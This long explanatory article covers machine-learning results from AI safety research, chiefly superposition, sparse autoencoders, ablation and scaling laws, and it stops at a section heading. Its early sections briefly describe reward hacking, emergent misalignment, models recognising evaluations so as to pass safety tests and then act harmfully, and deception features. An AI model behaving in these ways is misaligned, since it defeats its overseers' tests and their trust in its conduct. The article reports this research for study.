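# Basic machine learning findings that came from AI safety research

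## The safety questions behind the findings, and the basics of neural networks

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets those numbers. Several well-known results about neural networks came from researchers who worried that advanced AI systems might do serious harm and studied the networks to make them safe.

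Three of these results describe what happens inside a network. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can represent more features, or properties of the input, than they have dimensions. This is called superposition. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) worked out the mechanism behind grokking. In grokking, a network begins to perform well on unseen data long after it has fitted its training data. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) argued that induction heads, components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, may account for most of a language model's ability to learn from its prompt.

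The other four describe how training shapes behaviour. Developers often train language models against a reward model, a second network that predicts which outputs people prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how pushing that prediction too far makes the real result worse. The reversal curse is the failure of models trained on "A is B" to learn "B is A", reported in *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023). Emergent misalignment is the broad bad behaviour that can follow further training on one narrow kind of data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as uneven across test questions. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the example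 of a fondness for cats passed through sequences of numbers.

### Four questions about safety

Much of the agenda behind this work goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues. Public discussion of AI risk had focused on superintelligent agents with badly chosen goals. Amodei and colleagues thought these scenarios led to needless speculation, so they wrote instead about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They looked for problems that machine learning researchers could run experiments on straight away.

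The running example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is a robot that cleans an office. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker (a negative side effect), or switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). Its owners have time to judge only a little of its work, so it has to learn from few judgements (scalable oversight). It should try new ways of mopping without putting a wet mop into an electrical socket (safe exploration), and it should cope with a building unlike the one where it learned (distributional shift). *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later compared three of the five definitions with real cases and looked for aspects of those cases that such frameworks do not adequately address. The original list was still influential as a research agenda, and four of the seven findings come from papers that share at least one author with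 it: Dario Amodei and Chris Olah for superposition and induction heads, Jacob Steinhardt for the analysis of grokking, and John Schulman for overoptimization.

Reward hacking leads to the question of whether anyone can trust a learned goal once a system optimizes it hard. Amodei and colleagues trace one form of the problem to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Suppose that a robot's success at cleaning normally goes with the amount of bleach it uses. Reward it for using bleach, and it may pour the bleach down the drain. Gao and colleagues took up the same adage six years later for language models, and wrote that a better theory of it could be critical for avoiding "dangerous misalignment of future AI systems". (Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what people want from it.)

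Distributional shift raises a second question, which is how training data shapes behaviour outside the training domain. In 2016 researchers worried mostly that a system would perform badly on unfamiliar data without recognising it. For example, a speech system trained only on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones but remains confident in its wrong answers. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out that two networks can perform equally well on the training set but compute their answers in different ways, and so behave differently on other data. They add that most current alignment methods work by shaping a model's training data, so developers control its behaviour only indirectly. Emergent misalignment and subliminal learning are both cases in which training data produced unexpected behaviour.

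Three of the seven findings grew out of the question of whether people can read what a network computes. The 2016 agenda does not include this question among its five problems, but gives it a single line under related topics, as "transparency". Olah and others were already working on it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the modern programme to studies from 2017 onwards that made pictures of what parts of image networks respond to, and then to the "Circuits" project of 2020, which treated a network as a set of interpretable features joined by understandable algorithms. This work is now called mechanistic interpretability. Olsson and colleagues argue that understanding the structures that produce a model's outputs may help people address present safety problems more systematically and anticipate those of more powerful models. Sharkey, Batson and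 colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, put monitoring for signs of dangerous cognition first in their list of goals, which also includes better training and scientific discovery. People had looked inside networks for reasons like the last two long before, and by 2015 researchers outside AI safety had found single neurons that track quotation marks and line lengths in text.

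The last question is whether a model could recognise that it is being tested. The 2016 agenda mentions this once, in a remark that a capable enough agent might see through "trip wires", which are weak points planted to reveal an agent that cheats by exploiting them. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) took up the question in experiments on language models in *Taken out of context*. They were concerned that a model could score well on safety tests and then act harmfully in real use. The model would not need to see a test in advance, because its training data may include research papers that describe it. They therefore studied out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses facts from its training that are absent from the prompt. By late 2026 Barez and colleagues counted evaluation awareness, the field's current term for recognising a test, among the main reasons that tests of behaviour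 alone cannot establish that a model is safe.

### Three grades of provenance

A safety-motivated finding is a result about neural networks from researchers who gave AI safety as a reason for studying the question. These findings have rather different histories, and treating them all alike would give safety research too much credit, so this section sorts them into three grades.

The first is that researchers asked the question for safety reasons. The reversal curse qualifies indirectly. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland discovered it while working on a safety question for *Taken out of context*.

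In the second case, a phenomenon was found outside safety research and safety researchers *explained* it. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported the effect as part of a study of how networks generalise, and its abstract gives no safety reason for the work. Nanda and Steinhardt, who had each written safety papers before, were among those who found the mechanism behind it.

The third is that safety researchers *developed* an existing idea. Elhage and colleagues say that superposition "isn't a novel idea", and point to earlier speculation in interpretability, compressed sensing in mathematics and population codes in neuroscience. They claim to demonstrate superposition and to offer a theory of when it occurs.

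The grades can overlap. Gao and colleagues note that others had often observed overoptimization without measuring it carefully, so the effect was already known, but the scaling laws were new and motivated by safety. The evidence for a grade also varies in quality. Someone's employer is weak evidence, since Power and most of Power's co-authors worked at OpenAI, as did Gao and Schulman. A sentence about safety in a paper's introduction is stronger evidence, but it is easy to write, and the same people may have been just as curious about how networks work. A record of what someone was doing when the result appeared, such as the one for the reversal curse, is better than either.

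### Weights, loss and fine-tuning

The adjustable numbers in a network are called weights. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through simple nonlinear functions. The intermediate values are called activations. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with each input.

Training uses a measure of error called the training loss. For a language model, which predicts the next piece of text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 nats (the unit of the natural logarithm), and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.30 nats. The training procedure calculates how the loss would change with each weight, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Researchers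 also keep some data out of training to test the network. If it does well on the training data but badly on the test data, it has memorised more than it has generalised.

Many settings of the weights can reach the same low loss, and weight decay is a common way to favour some of them. At each step the procedure also shrinks every weight slightly towards zero:

new w = w − η · (slope of the loss with respect to w) − η · λ · w

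Here η is the step size and λ sets the strength of the decay. If η · λ is 0.001, a weight that has no effect on the loss shrinks by a thousandth per step and loses more than 99% of its size after 5,000 steps. For weights that the predictions need, the gradient of the loss counteracts this shrinkage. Weight decay therefore favours solutions that fit the training data with small weights, and it continues to do so after the training loss has stopped falling.

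Developers usually train a language model in stages. They first pretrain it on an enormous body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, such as instructions paired with good responses. Fine-tuning uses the same arithmetic as pretraining, and only the data change. Nothing in the procedure limits its effects to the subject of the new data.

### One sentence through a two-layer transformer

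Nearly all modern language models are transformers. A good model should continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. An idealised model with two layers could do this as follows.

The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; here there are five. It looks up a vector for each, say a list of 512 numbers. That vector starts off the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer adds to it twice. Leaving out some rescaling, the equations that Barez and colleagues give for a layer amount to

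h′ = h + Attn(h)

new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

where h is the residual stream as the layer receives it. Attn stands for the attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to the current one. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) stands for a small feed-forward network whose hidden units, the MLP neurons, work on one position at a time.

A head computes three vectors from the stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current position's query with the keys of that position and the earlier ones, and turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one. Then it sums the values using those weights and adds the result to the stream.

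In the first layer, an attention head at "cabinet" puts most of its weight on "to" and copies over the information that a preposition came before. An MLP neuron activates when the stream contains both "noun" and "after a preposition", and its output adds another direction, which in effect means "this noun is not the subject".

The second layer uses that addition when one of its heads forms a query at "cabinet" that matches the key at "keys". If the scores for the five tokens are 0, 4, 0, 0 and 1, "keys" receives about 0.91 of the weight, and the head copies "plural subject" to the last position. A neuron that responds to a plural subject when a verb is due then adds a direction that favours "are". Finally, the model scores the last vector against every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, perhaps 0.60 for "are" and 0.15 for "is".

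Real models seldom separate the steps so neatly, and large ones often have hundreds of layers, but the structure is the same. The final vector is the sum of the starting vector and everything that each head and each MLP has added, which matters a great deal to anyone trying to work out what each part of a model does. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation, like the one that produces "are".

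### Ablation as a test of cause

Suppose a researcher notices that the second-layer head puts most of its weight on "keys". This suggests that the head helps produce the answer, but its output might make no difference. To find out, the researcher can ablate the head, which means switching it off or replacing its output with something uninformative, then run the model again and compare the results. If the probability of "are" drops from 0.60 to 0.20, the head contributed to the answer. Olsson and colleagues performed more than 50,000 such ablations of attention heads across 34 transformers.

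The simplest replacement for the missing output is zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value, and there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the component. The model may then fail because it received an unusual value rather than because it lost something useful. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average activation over many inputs. Resample ablation substitutes the activation from a different input, for example "The key to the cabinet", which changes the subject's grammatical number and almost nothing else. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls resampling probably the most principled option, since every substitute is an activation that occurs naturally.

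Ablating a circuit tests whether a behaviour needs it, and ablating everything else tests whether the circuit is enough by itself. Barez and colleagues score the first test as one minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before, which for the head above gives 1 − 0.20/0.60, or about 0.67. They recommend comparing the results of both tests with ablations of randomly chosen parts of the same size, since ablating almost any large enough part of a network harms performance somewhat.

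A large drop under a sensible replacement is good evidence that a part matters. A small drop is harder to interpret, because when researchers knock out one component, later ones can make up some of the loss. *The Hydra Effect* is named after this self-repair. The head that copies "plural subject" might do most of this copying in the intact model and still look dispensable if a second head takes over when it is removed.

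## Superposition: how a network can store more features than it has dimensions

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

An idealised image classifier would have one neuron for each thing it looks for, such as a dog's snout, a left-facing curve or the colour red. Some neurons in real image networks behave like this, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. In large language models, neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be rare. Elhage and colleagues tried to explain why so many neurons are polysemantic.

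Much of the researchers' interest was practical. They hoped that people could one day be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone, and they thought a complete list of the model's features would be a powerful tool for this. They hoped to show, for example, that none of a model's deception features takes part in certain circuits, which requires knowing all the features. They did not expect to show that a model has no deception features, since a model that represents the world will probably represent bad behaviour too. If each neuron represented one feature, researchers could list the features by going through the neurons one by one, but polysemantic neurons rule this out.

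The superposition hypothesis explains why some neurons respond to several features. A network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its activations, and each neuron is one axis of that space. If there are more features than axes, the features cannot each have their own axis, so some neurons have to respond to more than one.

However, neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of two features that lie at right angles, each along its own neuron. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the feature directions still do not overlap. Random starting weights can also leave several features on one neuron, even when the network has more dimensions than it needs. Their definition of superposition therefore requires that the feature directions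 overlap and that a single decoder can recover the value of each feature to a stated accuracy.

### Word senses and compressed sensing

The earliest reference to superposition in neural networks that Elhage and colleagues knew of is by Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*. Language software often represents each word by one vector learned from text, even if the word has several meanings. "Tie" can be a piece of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act. Arora and colleagues argued that its vector is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate meanings would have had:

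v(tie) ≈ α₁ · v(clothing sense) + α₂ · v(match sense) + α₃ · v(act sense)

In their mathematical model of text, each sense's weight is its share of the word's occurrences, so a sense that accounts for 70% of them gets a weight of 0.7. To test the idea, they merged random pairs of words into artificial words with two meanings and compared the resulting vectors with the predicted sums. With 1,000 pairs and one common type of word vector, the average cosine similarity was 0.91 (1 would be a perfect match in direction). With 30,000 pairs it fell to 0.77. They also found about 2,000 directions, which they called discourse atoms, and showed that each word vector is approximately a sum of a few of them. An atom for clothing, for instance, would lie close to "shoe" and "jacket". They wanted to identify word senses automatically, a long-standing problem in language processing.

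Compressed sensing, the other main precursor, is a branch of mathematics about recovering a long list of numbers from a smaller number of measurements. This is impossible in general but often possible if most of the numbers are zero. For a list of n numbers of which k are nonzero, the number of measurements needed grows as k · log(n/k). With 10,000 numbers and 10 nonzero ones, this comes to about 69, times a constant. A compressed-sensing algorithm can use any amount of computation to recover the list, whereas one layer of a network can only multiply, add and apply a simple nonlinear function.

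These precursors made superposition plausible, but Elhage and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had unambiguously shown it arising in a neural network through ordinary training.

### The toy model

"Toy Models of Superposition" studies the effect in the smallest network that might show it, trained on artificial data. Using artificial data let the researchers choose the features themselves, whereas nobody knows the true list of features in a real network.

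Each input x is a list of n numbers, one for the strength of each feature. A number is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Most real features seem to be sparse in this sense. Few words in a body of text refer to Martin Luther King, for example. The network first compresses the input into a smaller number of dimensions, m:

h = Wx

Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i, so h is the sum of these directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature. The network then tries to reconstruct the input using the same directions:

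x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Multiplying by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each feature's direction. The numbers in b, called biases, shift the results up or down, and the ReLU function replaces every negative result with zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance Iᵢ:

L = Σ over inputs, Σ over i, of Iᵢ · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Given five features of different importance and two dimensions, the network represented more features as they became sparser. When no feature was ever absent, it gave the two most important features a dimension each and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. A larger network with 20 features and five dimensions behaved similarly. When Elhage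 and colleagues removed its ReLU, it kept only the five most important features, however sparse the data were. Researchers from Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results.

### Why sparse features can share a dimension

A simpler case from Shi and colleagues shows why superposition helps. Suppose a network has one dimension for two features, each independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Without superposition, the network stores the first feature perfectly and always outputs 0 for the second. Its error is 1 whenever the second feature is 1, so its average error is p.

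The alternative is to store the first feature as +1 and the second as −1. The decoder reads a positive number as the first feature and a negative one as the second. This works perfectly unless both features are on, in which case they cancel to zero and the decoder misses both. The average error is therefore 2p². If p is 0.05, the average error is 0.05 from ignoring a feature and 0.005 from sharing the dimension. Sharing is better whenever p is below one half, or below one third if the network that ignores a feature outputs its average value instead of zero.

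The ReLU is essential to this. Elhage and colleagues show that the loss of the network without it behaves like

L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ over i ≠ j of Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

where ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of a feature's direction. The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second is the cost of interference, the false signal that an active feature produces in the reading of any feature whose direction overlaps its own. Both positive and negative overlaps add to this cost, and for the network without a ReLU an extra feature is never worth it. With a ReLU, negative interference costs nothing as long as only one feature is active, because the function turns the false negative readings into zeros. A small negative bias can remove weak positive interference too, though it also shrinks the true signals.

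These savings largely disappear when several features are active together, but sparsity makes that rare. With five features and 90% sparsity, exactly one is active about 33% of the time and two or more about 8% of the time. At 50% sparsity, two or more are active about 81% of the time. Some inputs can't be recovered by any decoder. For example, three features can share a plane at angles of 120 degrees, and the network can read any one of them exactly when it is active alone. But if all three are equally active, their directions add up to zero, and the input looks the same as one with no active features.

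### Ignoring, sharing or replacing a feature

Importance matters as well as sparsity. In the example with two features and one dimension, let the first feature have importance 1 and the second importance I. Ignoring the second feature gives a loss of I · p, ignoring the first gives a loss of p, and sharing the dimension gives a loss of (1 + I) · p². For p = 0.2, the losses are as follows.

| Importance of the second feature | Ignore the second | Ignore the first | Share the dimension | Cheapest choice |
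|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.044 | Ignore the second |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 | Share |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.44 | Ignore the first |

Sharing gives the lowest loss when I is between 0.25 and 4. If the features are on only 1% of the time, that range widens to about 0.01 to 99.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size across a grid of sparsities and importances, and found regions for the same three outcomes with apparently sharp boundaries between them. They called this a phase change, by analogy with water freezing. Their theoretical calculation also gave a sudden jump, but it had to, because it compared only the three fixed arrangements. In a comment published with the original work, Tom McGrath of DeepMind worked out the loss exactly for a version without biases and reported that the best weights change smoothly in one part of the diagram and jump in another.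 McGrath also reported a fourth outcome, in which two common and important features point the same way and the network confuses them. Redwood Research found that the diagram looks quite different with other functions in place of the ReLU, so where the abrupt change occurs depends on the details of the toy model.

### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

When all the features are equally important and equally sparse, the directions form regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself:

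Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length one. A feature that overlaps no other has D = 1. Each member of an opposite pair has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The values of D clustered at a few fractions instead of varying smoothly with sparsity.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share of a dimension per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
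| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A network with 30 dimensions contains many of these shapes at right angles to one another, so the features in one do not interfere with those in another. Several of the shapes are also solutions to the Thomson problem of how repelling electrons arrange themselves on a sphere. They match because, with equal importances and no biases, the interference term acts like a repulsion between points on a sphere.

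Elhage and colleagues wrote that some of this seemed "too elegant to be true" and suspected that it was partly peculiar to their model. Later work supports their caution. Shi and colleagues describe a toy model with a different loss in which many features share one large block, and other toy models in which correlated features form clusters and rings. Even in the original model, unequal features distort the shapes. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features in a pentagon gradually rarer, the pentagon stretched and then collapsed into two opposite pairs, and the model dropped the rare feature. The model usually placed features that tend to occur together at right angles if there was room, and was more likely to place features that never occur together opposite each other.

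Rotating h doesn't change what the network can do, so none of these shapes involves individual neurons. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues applied a ReLU to h as well, which makes the direction of each axis matter. Features then lined up with neurons. As sparsity rose, neurons went from representing one feature to representing several, and both kinds of neuron could exist in the same network. The team also trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. With sparse enough inputs, it represented more features than it had neurons, so networks can calculate with features in superposition as well as store them. Many neurons in this network had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Researchers had already seen something similar in language models, where the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly often have an obvious common theme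 and those that activate it more weakly do not.

Attention heads may be under the same pressure. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jermyn, Olah and Conerly describe compressing five artificial attention patterns into two heads. This produced a very similar geometry, as long as the information the heads moved was sparse. The same notes invite other researchers to build a toy version of part of a language model that learns not to use superposition, which would give the hypothesis a worked-out alternative.

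### How much overlap is unavoidable

At most m directions in m dimensions can all be at right angles. If a network needs more, a classical result known as the Welch bound gives the least overlap it must accept. Take v vectors of length one and define the overlap of two vectors as their dot product, which is 0 for vectors at right angles and 1 for identical ones. Then

largest overlap ≥ √((v − m) / (m(v − 1)))

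The proof uses a v × v table of all the overlaps. The diagonal entries are all 1, because each vector overlaps itself completely, so the eigenvalues of the table add up to v. At most m of the eigenvalues are nonzero, because the vectors lie in m dimensions, so their squares add up to at least v²/m. The squared entries of the table have the same total as the squared eigenvalues. Subtracting v for the diagonal leaves at least v(v − m)/m for the other v(v − 1) entries, so the average squared overlap between different vectors is at least (v − m)/(m(v − 1)). The largest overlap is at least the square root of that.

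For 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, the bound is √(900 / (100 × 999)), or about 0.095. The closest two directions could in principle be about 85 degrees apart instead of 90. Ten times as many features would raise the bound only to 0.0995, because it approaches 1/√m, here 0.1, as v grows. The bound is a minimum that may not be achievable. A set of vectors can reach it only if there are no more than m(m + 1)/2 of them, or 5,050 in 100 dimensions.

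An overlap of 0.095 is harmless when only one feature is active, because each false reading is less than a tenth of the true one. If ten features are active at full strength, their combined interference with an eleventh could reach 0.95 in the worst case, almost as large as a real signal. The number of features active at once therefore limits superposition more severely than the total number of features.

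### Why larger models have lower loss

The same geometry may help explain why the loss of language models falls approximately as a power law as they get larger. Under this law, each doubling in size reduces the avoidable part of the loss by about the same fraction. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) adapted the toy model to study why this happens. They gave the features different frequencies, as words have in real text, and varied the width m.

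They also needed to control the amount of superposition without changing the data, so they used weight decay. Ordinary weight decay shrinks the directions of rare features towards zero, so the network represents only the most frequent features. Liu and colleagues call this weak superposition. They then reversed the sign of the decay and changed its form so that it pushed every direction towards length one. This made the network represent all the features with some overlap, which is strong superposition.

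Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the features the network ignores. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1. If the network represents the top m features perfectly, the total frequency of the rest falls as 1/m^(α−1). With α = 1.2, doubling the width, and so m, cuts the loss by only about 13%. The loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

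Under strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference between them. When feature j is active, it adds a false signal of about Wᵢ · Wⱼ to the reading of feature i, and the squared error is the square of that overlap. The typical overlap is about 1/√m, where m is the network's width, so the loss falls as 1/m. The feature frequencies hardly affect this rate. In networks with 10,240 features, Liu and colleagues obtained exponents close to 1 for three very different frequency distributions.

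The simple rule fails when frequencies fall off steeply, with α above about 1.5. Only about m²/2 directions can stay nearly at right angles, and the rarer features beyond that number overlap more. Their contribution falls as 1/m^(2(α−1)), and the measured exponent was approximately the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1). Liu and colleagues found this pattern by experiment and could explain only its two extremes.

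They then examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the final matrix, which produces the vocabulary scores. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m, and token frequencies had an exponent near 1, well within the range where the simple rule should hold. After allowing for the part of the loss that does not depend on size, they fitted a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for Chinchilla, a set of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling, implied 0.88 ± 0.06.

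These numbers are close to the prediction, although 0.91 differs from 1 by a little more than twice the stated uncertainty. The larger problem is that a matching exponent does not identify the cause. Shi and colleagues point out that the overlaps come from the final matrix alone and do not show what drives the loss in the rest of the network. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter the width or the feature statistics. Older theories also derive a 1/m law from the averaging of random errors, but for models that are large relative to their data. Liu and colleagues argue that language models are small relative to theirs. Real models also usually get deeper as they get wider, so the fitted exponent mixes the effects of width and depth. The theory does not describe the effect of depth precisely, and Liu and colleagues expect depth to matter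 more above 70 billion parameters.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, have since studied how to divide a fixed number of parameters between depth and width. They used a combined measure of how strongly a network's output responds to its inputs and how much those responses overlap. Among the best-shaped language models at each size, those with a lower value had a lower loss.

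If superposition drives scaling, safety research faces a conflict. Liu and colleagues propose encouraging superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones. Elhage and colleagues hoped to remove it, or to undo it after training with tools such as sparse autoencoders. They already expected that a model without superposition would perform worse for its size.

### Superposition and the speed of training

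Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, studied how fast the loss falls during training. They trained a small "student" network to copy a fixed "teacher" that multiplies each of 1,024 features by a set amount. One version of the student had a dimension for every feature, and the other used fixed random directions to squeeze the features into fewer dimensions, for example 512.

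Without superposition, the student learned the features in order, the most frequent first. If frequencies fall as 1/i^a and the teacher's multipliers as 1/i^b, the loss falls with training time t as 1/t^((a+2b−1)/a). For a = 1.1 and b = 0 the exponent is about 0.09, so doubling the training time reduces the loss by only 6%. With superposition, the exponent was close to 1 for every combination of a and b that Chen and colleagues tried, so doubling the time roughly halved the loss. They attribute the difference to each of the student's dimensions receiving signals from both common and rare features, so that the student learns them all at once. At a point in training when the student without superposition had learned about 400 features and barely started on the rest, the student with superposition had partly learned all 1,024.

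The advantage holds only in the middle of training. The compressed student's loss eventually reaches a minimum above zero, while the other student's can keep falling towards zero. The students also differed in more than compression, because only the compressed one had biases and a ReLU, and the exponent of 1 does not appear without them. The compressed student's feature directions were random and fixed, whereas a real model learns its own. Chen and colleagues could explain why superposition evens out the learning of different features, but not why the exponent settles at 1.

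## Whether real networks use superposition

Small networks trained on sparse artificial data use superposition, but networks trained on photographs or text may not. A network may also use it in some parts and not in others. A transformer could store more features in its residual stream than the stream has dimensions, represent more features in an MLP layer than the layer has neurons, or compute more new features than it has neurons to compute them with. Researchers have called all three "superposition", but evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

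### A car feature among dog neurons

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea with an example from InceptionV1, an image classifier. The paper proposed studying single neurons and even single weights, and found that many connections formed understandable algorithms. One neuron detected cars by combining detectors for wheels and windows. But in the next layer, the network seemed to spread the car feature over a set of neurons that mainly detected dogs.

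"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" suggested that InceptionV1 spreads its car feature across dog neurons to save neurons. Few photographs show both a car and a dog close up, so the same neurons could represent both, and a later neuron could detect cars from the particular combination of dog neurons they activate. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so the example is evidence only about superposition in neurons.

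### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a layer does hold more features than neurons, researchers need some way to get them out. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. They worked on a transformer with a single layer, 512 MLP neurons and a residual stream 128 numbers wide. Let x be the list of 512 neuron activations at one token. The autoencoder computes

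f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x′ = W_d f + b_d

Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_d is that feature's direction, with length one. In the run that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, f had 4,096 entries, eight times the number of neurons. Training minimises

L = average over inputs of ( ‖x − x′‖² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ )

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, and λ sets its size.

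Suppose x is 3 times some direction d. If the dictionary contains d, the autoencoder can use it at strength 3, for a penalty of 3λ. Building x from two directions that lie 45 degrees either side of d takes a strength of 2.12 on each, for a penalty of 4.24λ. The penalty therefore favours dictionaries in which common patterns have their own directions. It also makes the autoencoder underestimate the feature's strength. If the autoencoder uses d at strength f, the loss is (3 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 3 − λ/2.

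After training on 8 billion activation vectors, the dictionary contained features for Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of encoding data as text). The base64 feature's correlation with the most similar neuron was only 0.18, and no neuron had Hebrew among the examples that activated it most strongly. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, had close counterparts to all four features, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.92.

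One of the researchers then scored features and neurons on how easy they were to interpret, on a scale up to 14, without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the scorer could not form a hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12. The examples came from the whole range of activation strengths, because a neuron's strongest examples can look consistent when its weaker ones are less so. As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the transformer's weights and trained another autoencoder on it. They could make little sense of the features it found, apart from those for single tokens, so the structure does not come from the text alone.

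This is good evidence that some readable directions are not single neurons. It is weaker evidence about how many features there are, because the researchers choose the size of the dictionary. A dictionary with 512 features had one feature for base64, a dictionary with 4,096 had three, and a dictionary with 16,384 had many more.

In 2024, Anthropic trained larger dictionaries, with up to 34 million features, on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. One of Anthropic's features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model described itself as the bridge. Both companies decomposed the residual stream instead of the MLP neurons studied in 2023, so their results concern superposition in a different part of the network.

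### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Bricken and colleagues also tried to train models without superposition. In the extreme case, they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, which makes it impossible to spread a feature over several neurons, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

The paper uses a small example to explain why training can favour a neuron that responds to more than one feature. Four features are equally common and never occur together, and each is followed by a different token, A, B, C or D. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model predicts A perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ · ln 3, or 0.82 nats. If the neuron responds to the first two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2,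 or 0.69 nats.

A polysemantic neuron is not in itself evidence of superposition, because rotated feature directions and chance patterns in the starting weights can also produce one. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

### What the autoencoders missed

To find out how much an autoencoder misses, researchers replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure the loss. In the one-layer transformer, the main dictionary preserved 79% of the improvement in loss that the MLP layer provides, and a dictionary of 131,072 features preserved 94.5%. These percentages look high partly because the baseline is a very poor model, one with its MLP layer switched off. In 2024, OpenAI's researchers used a stricter measure, the training compute needed to reach the same loss. With the reconstruction from a 16-million-feature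 autoencoder, GPT-4 did about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

In 2025 autoencoder features also compared badly with simpler methods on practical tasks. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in prompts, a linear probe (one direction fitted to labelled examples) worked better on unfamiliar kinds of prompt than classifiers built from autoencoder features. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering models towards a chosen concept, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and autoencoders were not competitive.

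The readability scores also have problems. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. These results don't show that real networks lack superposition, since a poor method can fail to recover features that exist, but they do weaken the case for giving up on neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), by Arora, Wu and colleagues, returned to neurons after Arora and Wu had worked on AxBench. It found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do.

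### Cammarata's rereading

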